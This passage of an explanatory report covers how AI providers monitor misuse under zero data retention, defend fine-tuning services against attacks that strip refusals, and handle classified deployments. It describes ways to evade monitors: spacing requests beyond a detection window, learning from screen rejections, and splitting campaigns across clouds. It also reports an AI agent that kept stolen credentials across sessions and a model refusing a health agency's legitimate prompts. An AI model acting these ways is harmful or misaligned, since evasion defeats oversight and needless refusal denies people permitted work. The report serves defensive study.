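2. If the classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
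4. Automated systems examine related records together.
5. If they find a likely risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

The second step limits what the fourth can find. In Houze's example, neither conversation looks harmful, so the classifier may refer neither. If the system also samples one interaction in ten at random, it would store both conversations only one time in a hundred. OpenAI could improve those odds by setting a low threshold for referral or by sampling whole accounts instead of single interactions, but either change would mean storing more.

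The privacy promise covers OpenAI's personnel, but automated systems still process the content, as Convective points out. If the customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. The monitoring software still has to read the text, so the customer must trust that OpenAI runs only the software it has described. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes confidential computing (hardware that shields data in use) and remote attestation as stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

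OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper that month, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check the central claim until then. OpenAI's API documentation now refers customers to the paper, whose Appendix A covers when OpenAI stores content on its own infrastructure.

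### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

At the start of September, Anthropic dropped its 30-day data retention rule for its newest models. The rule had kept banks, health-care providers and law firms from adopting them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system designed with more than 100 of those customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

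Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer's own staff for review. Many regulated firms had asked for this because the law restricts who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and their staff are already cleared to see them.

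Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A company that says it uses the system may have turned on only one, so anyone relying on that statement should ask which. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must also find people to handle the alerts. It also criticises Anthropic for not giving the length of the rolling window, since an attacker could escape notice by spacing requests further apart than the window.

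The system entered public beta in November, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on the 24th. Each alert is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses and can be loaded into the customer's usual security software. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent example of what such monitoring is meant to catch. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

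Wells Fargo's security chief had praised the design in September because the bank would keep its data while Anthropic ran the detection. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, by contrast, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, Pogorelec reports. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. Dividing the monitoring among operators keeps data where customers want it, but it also helps attackers, because a campaign spread over Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform leaves each operator with only part of the evidence.

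The design restores detection across sessions, but the provider isn't allowed to use the monitored conversations to train models or classifiers. Developers therefore still don't get the real examples they use to improve their filters and probes.

Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their internal business applications without making them wait for the new system. Until these customers move to the new safeguards, Anthropic has no stored traffic from them, although it had called such traffic essential for these models. Anthropic says that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers and that it can withdraw the offer in response to misuse.

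### When the customer is the misuser

The table compares the arrangements. "Reads" refers to people, since automated systems process the text in every case.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and outputs | Who reads them | Who runs detection | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock with zero data retention | Nobody | Nobody at AWS or the developer | AWS, one request at a time | AWS |
| 30-day rule on Bedrock, June 2026 terms | Anthropic, after AWS shares them | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Anthropic | Anthropic, with AWS's help |
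| 30-day rule on Bedrock, current terms for Fable | AWS | AWS, if it reviews them | AWS | AWS |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, for referred or sampled interactions | Customer | OpenAI | OpenAI and customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, bought from Anthropic | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer; Anthropic can enforce its usage policy |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or Google Cloud | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider | Customer; Anthropic's usage policy still applies |

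If a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, or an agent has exceeded its instructions, the bank is the victim. It makes sense to send the bank the alert, because it wants to stop the activity and knows better than any outsider what its staff normally do. A dishonest employee is a similar case, as long as someone other than that employee reviews the alerts.

If the company itself is planning the attack, the alert goes to the attacker, who can ignore it and may learn which behaviour to avoid next time. Under the June version of the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the flagged conversations without the customer's cooperation.

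Private Safety Processing falls between these two. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that in the August disagreement Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI would leave the case with the customer and keep the alert. The alert lets OpenAI suspend an account even if its owner denies everything. But OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity whether it has found an attacker or a security firm testing a client's defences, and an honest firm may have to hand over confidential text to clear itself. In its September announcement, Anthropic said the flags go to the customer and mentioned no equivalent signal to itself.

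A dishonest customer could also delete the evidence, since it controls the storage. OpenAI could tell from its index that a record was missing, but not what the record contained.

Both companies have kept some power to intervene. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. But it must first give the customer written notice, and a guilty customer could then stop or move elsewhere. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI always keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has people review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

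Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for its new system, so a buyer can't yet compare the two systems with each other or with the 30-day rule. Protection against malicious customers depends heavily on which customers the companies approve. OpenAI must approve each customer for zero data retention. For models that normally require storage, AWS and the developer consider exceptions account by account. This screening is weaker when an approved customer resells access. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero data retention to their own business customers, and the seller may then know far more than Anthropic about who is typing the prompts.

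## Fine-tuning services that keep the weights

The customers in the previous section used a model as its developer had trained it. With a fine-tuning service, the provider still holds the weights, but the customer chooses the data used to change them.

Fine-tuning on very little data can break a model's safeguards. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's public service, at a cost of less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests to write malware.

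### One job from upload to deployment

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts replies to patients in the hospital's style, and uploads 5,000 patients' letters with the staff's replies. The provider can intervene at five points.

1. Before it accepts any data, it can check who the customer is and what the model is for.
2. When the data arrives, it can screen the examples for harmful content.
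3. During training, it can constrain what the model learns.
4. Before deployment, it can test the new model and compare it with the old one.
5. Once the model is in use, it can filter and monitor the traffic.

A job costs 20 cents, so the price doesn't deter attackers. Checking customers helps mainly by making a second attempt harder, since an attacker who gets caught loses an account that took some effort to get. These checks don't help the hospital, which intends no harm but may still end up with a less safe model.

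For the last step, the provider can use the same filters and probes as a developer that serves its own model, although a provider with thousands of customers' models would have to retest its probes on each one. A provider may reserve the right to monitor without promising to do so. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* let the company review customers' use and content, by machine or by hand, but say that it has no obligation to.

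### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Training reduces a model's error on its training examples. If none of the hospital's letters contains a harmful request, the job doesn't reward the model for refusing one. The weights that produce refusals also affect other behaviour, so training on letters can change them as a side effect. Data in which every request gets a helpful answer may also teach the model to answer everything.

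How much this matters depends on the data. Researchers usually measure the damage with a harmful score, the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model marks as harmful. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an aligned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 film reviews and got a harmful score of 34.6%. The score was about 34% when they fine-tuned only on alignment data instead, so the reviews had done almost no harm. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the score rose to 49.1%.

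Broader data is riskier. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) points out that even Alpaca, a harmless, widely used set of general instructions and answers, can interfere with a model's safeguards. The risk from the hospital's letters is probably between that of film reviews and that of Alpaca, but the provider can't tell where without testing the trained model.

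### Screening the training data

Microsoft automatically screens training data when a customer imports it. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer isn't charged and receives a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. This helps honest customers remove the offending examples but also shows dishonest ones what the screen catches, so a provider should count each account's failed uploads.

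Screens also miss some harmful examples. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues used as a filter passes 7.71% of them. If 500 of 5,000 examples were harmful, about 39 would get through, and ten were enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. Across tests in which 10% to 100% of the data was harmful, filtering lowered the average harmful score from 45.9% to 39.1%. Adding their training method lowered it to 34.2%, so combining a screen with a constraint on training works better than using either alone.

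Even a more accurate screen, if it reads examples one at a time, can find only harm that a single example contains. A dataset can also teach harmful behaviour through a pattern across many examples, each of which would look acceptable to a careful reader. Egler and colleagues gathered eight attacks from published research, and basic content moderation of the datasets detected none of them.

### Mixing in safety examples

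The simplest way to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained three open models on the mixtures.

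Even 100 safety examples made the answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 reduced the harm substantially. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. But with 2,000 examples, the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. Examples phrased as questions ("How do I...") gave less protection against harmful requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to...").

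Later papers call this method SafeInstr. It needs alignment data but no change to the training procedure, so a customer can use it without the provider's help. The hospital could add a few hundred harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, to its letters before uploading them, as long as the provider's screen doesn't reject the questions.

The ordinary instructions in this experiment were harmless, but a customer who wants to remove the refusals can outweigh the safety examples with harmful ones. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) tested this on jobs of 1,000 examples, with 100 safety examples for the defense. With SafeInstr, the harmful score was 3.1% when 5% of the customer's data was harmful and 37.5% when 25% was.

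### Alternating between user data and alignment data

With Lisa, the provider trains on alignment data for some steps, then on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Huang and colleagues first tried alternation alone, on film reviews with 10% harmful data. When half the steps used alignment data, the harmful score fell from 51.6% to 46%, but the provider would have to pay for those steps on every job. When the researchers cut that share to a tenth, the score rose to 48.4%.

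They suspected drift as the cause, because the weights moved a long way from where the previous phase had left them. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In each phase, the model minimises

loss + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w is the current weights, w₀ is the weights at the end of the previous phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. The penalty therefore allows small adjustments but strongly discourages large ones. With ρ = 1, changing one weight by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss, while changing it by 1 adds 0.5.

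Lisa had an average harmful score of 39.6% across five mixtures when a tenth of the steps used alignment data, compared with 48.3% without a defense. Accuracy on the reviews fell by about half a percentage point. Training took 8.3% longer and needed about 3 GB more memory, which a provider could easily handle. On school maths problems, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama 2 7B but rose from 24.3% to 28% for Mistral 7B.

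Using the penalty without alignment data gave an even lower harmful score, 32.5%, but accuracy on the reviews fell to 87%. The model stayed close to its starting point, which preserved its refusals but stopped it from learning the task properly. The alignment phases let the model move further without losing as much of its safety training.

Lisa needs an aligned checkpoint to start from, alignment data, and control over the training procedure. The provider has all three, but a customer who can only upload a file doesn't control the training procedure.

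### Gradient surgery

Lisa limits how far the weights move, and Yi and colleagues propose SafeGrad, which limits the direction instead. A gradient lists, for each trainable weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient.

At every step, SafeGrad computes one gradient from the customer's examples, g_user, and another from alignment examples, g_align. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the dot product g_user · g_align. If this is negative, a step that improves the customer's task would make the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part of the user gradient:

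g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) × g_align

For example, a model with only two weights might have g_user = (3, −1) and g_align = (0, 1). The dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of g_align is 0² + 1² = 1, so the rule gives g′ = (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). The customer's data still has its full effect on the first weight but no longer changes the second, where it was working against safety.

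SafeGrad then adds the alignment gradient. If it counts equally with the user gradient, the result is (3, 1), and the step improves both the customer's task and the model's safety. Adding the two original gradients instead would give (3, 0), with the customer's data cancelling out the safety training.

Conflicts in real jobs are milder than in the two-weight example, where the cosine similarity is about −0.32. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 for a job with no harmful data, which leaves the surgery little to remove. They measured −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

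SafeGrad also uses a different alignment loss, which penalises differences between the model's probabilities for every possible next token and those from a frozen copy of the aligned checkpoint. The model learns more from each example this way than from ordinary training, which rewards it for reproducing one particular refusal. With only ten alignment examples, the harmful score was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% under the ordinary loss.

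The table compares the three methods under the same conditions. The model was Gemma 3 4B, and the customer's task was to classify film reviews.

| Method | What it needs besides the customer's data | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Nothing | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | Alignment data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
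| Lisa | Alignment data and a changed training procedure | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | Alignment data, a changed training procedure and a frozen aligned checkpoint | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad is clearly the best of these when a customer uploads a lot of harmful data, but it also uses the most GPU memory, at 27.7 gigabyte-hours, nearly four times as much as undefended training. Removing the frozen copy reduced this to 14.4 gigabyte-hours but raised the harmful score in that test from 4.4% to 11.7%.

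The harmful examples, the alignment examples and the malicious test prompts all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. The alignment examples therefore covered much the same kinds of harm as the attack, which favoured the defense. The harmful examples were also openly harmful. Examples that each look harmless might produce a gradient that does not conflict with the alignment gradient, and the surgery would then not change it.

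*Safety Anchor* (2026) makes a broader objection to constraints on training. Many different weight settings produce the same behaviour, so training can reach the harmful behaviour by a route that the constraint doesn't block. SafeGrad's steady scores suggest that plainly harmful examples don't easily lead training to such a route in a job of 1,000 examples. The scores are weaker evidence about a customer who knows which defense the provider uses and designs the data to get around it.

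Yi and colleagues also tested a defense that needs far fewer resources, in which the provider trains the model without a safety prompt and adds one when the model is in use. The average harmful score was 11.7%, lower than with SafeInstr or Lisa. But a customer who could take the weights elsewhere could leave the prompt out.

### Antibody

In *Antibody*, the provider aligns the model before the customer uploads anything, using one dataset of harmful questions with refusals and another of harmful questions with harmful answers. The provider looks for weights at which the loss on harmful answers is flat, meaning that a small change in the weights hardly reduces it. Training follows the slope of the loss, so harmful examples in a later fine-tuning job have little effect at first.

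Small effects can add up over a long job, so the provider also gives each of the customer's examples a weight. It computes

r = log(probability of the customer's answer / probability of a stock refusal)

using the model in training. An aligned model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get a low r. The provider turns these scores into weights by computing e^(r/τ) for each example and dividing by the total for the batch, where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. In a batch of two, with τ = 1, a patient's letter with r = 2 would get a weight of 0.98 and a harmful example with r = −2 would get 0.02.

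This works only while the model still tends to refuse. The provider therefore prepares for the attack during alignment by shifting the weights in the direction harmful data would push them and training the model to refuse even with the shifted weights.

Without a defense, the model's harmful score after fine-tuning on school maths problems with 20% harmful data was 23.9%. Flattening the loss reduced it to 13%, weighting the examples to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training to 1.2%. The model also answered 15.1% of maths problems correctly, compared with 10.9% after training without a defense.

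Across four tasks, the average harmful score was 7% for Antibody, 15.3% for Lisa and 33.6% without a defense. But Antibody did worse than Lisa on one of the four, a set of open-ended instructions called AlpacaEval, where it scored 24.2% and Lisa scored 11.4%. The size of that gap is uncertain because the comparison comes from a single run on 700 examples, but the result matters because many customers' data, including the hospital's letters, looks more like open-ended instructions than like film reviews or maths problems.

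Lisa's average is 39.6% in its own paper, 32.8% in Yi and colleagues' paper and 15.3% in *Antibody*. The papers used different models, tasks and moderation models, so a buyer should compare defenses only within one experiment, ideally one run on data like their own.

Antibody also requires more from the provider than the other methods. A company that fine-tunes its own models can build Antibody's first stage into its alignment training, but a provider that fine-tunes other companies' models would have to align each of them again and would need both datasets to do it.

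### Auditing the finished job

After training, the provider can repair the weights or refuse to deploy them, but it must first detect a problem. Microsoft tests each fine-tuned model for harmful responses before making it available. Customers can also pause a job and use the partly trained model after Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on that checkpoint.

A standard test can miss a model that misbehaves only in circumstances its fine-tuning data prepared it for. Egler and colleagues therefore gave an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, the fine-tuning data and access to the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent reads examples from the data, infers what behavior they might produce, and tests both models for it. If only the fine-tuned model misbehaves, the fine-tuning probably caused it. The agent can also get a summary of the whole dataset, run 330 standard harmful prompts, adapt those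 prompts to the attack it suspects, and write code. It finishes by giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune eight models with known attacks and five with harmless data, then audited each one 20 times. With all the main tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs. The next table shows how these results changed with what the agent had access to.

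| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and adapted prompts | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the dataset and code | 56.2% |

The training data is decisive because the agent uses it to work out what to test. An outside auditor who could only query the two models would have caught almost nothing.

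Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are attacks. At these rates, the agent would flag about 6 of the attacks and about 10 of the 990 harmless jobs. If the provider rejected every flagged job, it would turn away more honest customers than attackers. It could reasonably hold the 16 flagged jobs for a person to review, which isn't much work. The roughly 4 attacks that the agent missed would still go through.

The 1% figure comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. If the true rate were 3%, 100 audits would still produce at most one false alarm about a fifth of the time, and the provider would face about 30 false alarms in 1,000 jobs. The audits also covered only five harmless jobs, but the researchers deliberately included difficult ones, so ordinary jobs might cause fewer false alarms.

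Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Another had learned to write insecure code for teaching, a skill someone could misuse. In such cases the customer has done nothing wrong, and the provider could offer to retrain the model with safety examples instead of closing the account.

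Repeating the audit makes it more reliable. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten separate audits of the same job, using only the training data and questions to the models. It caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. But if each attack had an independent 56.2% chance of being detected, an attacker who tried three times would have about an 82% chance of evading detection at least once. The audit therefore works much better if the provider acts against an account the first time it confirms an attack.

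A provider can also inspect the weights. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions in which they differ most. These directions correspond to newly learned behaviour, and the provider can monitor the model's activations along them during use. After low-rank fine-tuning, the provider doesn't need to subtract, because the update BA is the difference. The method doesn't require the training data, so it could help when a customer's data is confidential. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a similar comparison of weights and another that needs only the two models' outputs.

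### Which providers still offer this arrangement

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is phasing out the fine-tuning service that Egler and colleagues used for their tests. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new self-serve jobs from 6 January 2027.

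Fine-tuned models already in use last only as long as their base models. The shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 was 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommends newer base models as replacements, but these lack the customer's fine-tuning. The company normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model but can give less for safety reasons. It can therefore withdraw every customer's version of a model at once, including versions with undiscovered faults.

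Microsoft also keeps the weights. It says customers who fine-tune a model through its serverless service, where Microsoft manages the machines, can't download the result. They have exclusive use of it, can delete it at any time and can add their own encryption key. They can also copy fine-tuned models between regions and subscriptions within their organisation, and train the copies further. The copies stay on Microsoft's cloud, so its filters can still cover them, but anyone withdrawing a faulty model has to find every copy.

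Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, lets customers download the weights it produces. It fine-tunes open-weight models, including very large ones such as Qwen-235B-A22B, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, customers can merge the downloaded weights with the base model or keep them as a separate low-rank update, and can publish either version on Hugging Face. They can also share a checkpoint with other Tinker users without downloading it.

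Until a customer downloads the weights, Tinker could apply any safeguard in this section that it has the data for. After that, the customer can undo the safeguards. For models that Thinking Machines releases itself, its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the weights or uses a modified version, but the company may not be able to tell when someone breaks those terms on their own machine.

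The risk of letting customers export weights depends on the base model. Anyone can already download Qwen and fine-tune it on rented machines, so Tinker saves an attacker time and technical work, but the attacker could make the same model without it. If a provider let customers export a complete fine-tuned version of a closed model, it would also be giving away the closed model. Exporting only the low-rank update would avoid this, but customers couldn't run the update without the base weights.

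Google and Amazon have also offered fine-tuning. In 2025, Egler and colleagues listed Google's service for Gemini and Amazon Bedrock's for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Customers of Amazon's Nova Forge could easily mix safety examples into their training data if the data Amazon curates for them contains any. Both companies offer other developers' models as well as their own, and the right to export trained weights may differ between models. A customer who plans to move a model later would benefit from checking that model's terms before paying to train it.

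## Models installed on a customer's own or classified systems

Some customers get a model onto their own machines by exporting its weights from a fine-tuning service. Others buy a model to run on their own machines from the start. A hospital may have to keep patients' records in its own building, and intelligence agencies do much of their work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

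If the developer can't reach the machines running its model, it gets no live logs and can't force an update or withdraw the model. If a thousand hospitals had been running their own copies of the faulty GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to wait for complaints, send out a replacement and rely on each hospital to install it.

The same isolation benefits the customer. Nobody outside the customer's organization reads its prompts, and the model doesn't change without warning. When AWS revoked access to Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026, customers lost the model immediately, but an installed copy would have kept running.

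Refusal training still works on an installed copy, but the customer has to run any filters and probes. That suits a hospital that wants to stop its own staff from misusing the model. A developer that worries about what the customer itself will do can rely only on the training it did beforehand and the contract.

Where the machines are located matters less than how they are connected and who administers them. A server in the hospital's basement can send logs to the developer and fetch updates every night if both sides agree, while a cloud company's data centre can be completely closed to the developer. Two companies' dealings with the US Department of War, the current name of the Department of Defense, show how different the results can be.

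### Claude on classified networks

The Department began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national-security work, in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of the Department's contracts.

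One of the Department's stated reasons was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, asked whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, that it could do so only before operational deployment. The company said that after deployment it can't see how the Department uses Claude and can't alter the model or shut it off. It also "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". Its engineers can work on a deployed model only if the Department gives them access and supervises them.

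The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the second lawsuit, adds details that the government did not dispute. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The ban on the two uses is therefore purely contractual. A deployed Claude model never changes on its own. To update it, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

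Refusal training can interfere with a government customer's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. If a fix requires new weights, it will take longer on a classified network, where every new model must be tested first.

Anthropic said the first limit was needed because Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians. It said the second was needed because surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with vast amounts of information about Americans. In court, the company argued that its lack of access meant it could not veto a military operation even if it wanted to. For the same reason, it can't check whether the Department is keeping to the limits.

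### What Anthropic knew about the Minab strike

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, a targeting system made by the defense contractor Palantir, reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Department had given itself up to six months to phase Claude out.

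In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

His answer fits the company's account in court but can't confirm it, because both come from the company. The Department and its contractors hold any prompts, outputs and risk scores that would settle the question. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

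### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safeguards that OpenAI runs, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will also be involved. OpenAI will not supply models without safety training or install any models on edge devices, which process data locally instead of in a data centre.

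The company argues that other laboratories removed safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas its own set-up lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, so the cloud-only rule excludes them. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses, in a post quoted by Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

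The contract allows the Department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Department policy requires human control. An amendment announced on 2 March rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

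The cloud-only rule may exclude less than OpenAI suggests. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that mass surveillance needs so much data that it practically has to run in the cloud. Much of the identifying and tracking of targets also happens there, even if another system fires the weapon. The classifiers therefore have to catch most of the prohibited uses. This is difficult because a request to match phone locations to names reads much the same whether the phones belong to Americans or foreigners, and the text of a targeting request may not show whether a person will review the proposed target.

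OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify detection rates, whether the classifiers can block a request or only flag it, or who reviews the flags. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted in the California order.

The table follows each company's own description. Neither company has published its full contract.

| | Claude Gov, according to Anthropic | OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI |
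|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partner platforms and secure government systems | Cloud only |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's staff | Access only if the Department grants it | Cleared engineers and safety researchers involved |
| Limits on use | Two outright bans | Lawful uses, with stated limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions |
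| How the developer could detect a breach | No technical means | Classifiers and cleared staff |

Anthropic had reason to stress the limits of its control, because it was answering a charge that it could sabotage military systems. OpenAI was answering critics of its deal, so it had reason to emphasize the control it had. Anthropic's account has somewhat more support, because the government did not dispute its main points in California. In the appeals court, however, the Department submitted a declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery.

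### The court rulings on updates

The government's argument changed during the litigation. On 17 March, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers then told the California court that the Department's true concern was a "poisoned" new version, not real-time access. Lawfare describes a related worry that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its own moral views.

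The California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She reasoned that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the technology did not set Anthropic apart. She also reasoned that the government had shown no basis for expecting sabotage. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit considered a separate designation under a broader law. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a real-time kill switch, since the Department would still be left with an unpredictable model (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). He wrote the 2–1 decision against Anthropic, issued on 25 September.

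According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about the kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. The judges wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers subversion and deceit, and that Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

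Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. The full court will probably agree, argues Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The majority's point about updates applies to every installed model, whatever happens on appeal. A buyer has to test new versions, trust the seller, or refuse updates and keep using an ageing model. Safeguards that the seller runs raise a similar problem. If OpenAI can tighten a classifier that blocks requests, it can also interrupt the Department's work, and the Department said it feared Anthropic having that power.

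### Commercial licences

Ordinary businesses face a milder form of the same choice. Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of many models and licenses others for customers to run themselves. A customer with ordinary weight files can read them, record activations, train a probe and fine-tune the model, although the licence may restrict how the customer uses the result. The customer must also supply its own filters and decide when to install a new version.

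Cohere installs models in customers' private clouds or on their premises, and has published the weights of several models for non-commercial use. For a commercial installation, the contract determines whether the customer may fine-tune the model. Cohere's models have safety modes that set how cautious the answers should be, but the customer's engineers choose the mode.

With Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, the customer sends prompts to a Gemini service on hardware in its own building, and Google supplies the model and its updates. The customer can't read the weights if the installation uses the protection that Google Cloud's documentation recommends. A connected installation can receive updates from Google over the network. On an air-gapped installation, an operator has to bring them in, so how soon a safety fix arrives depends on the operator.

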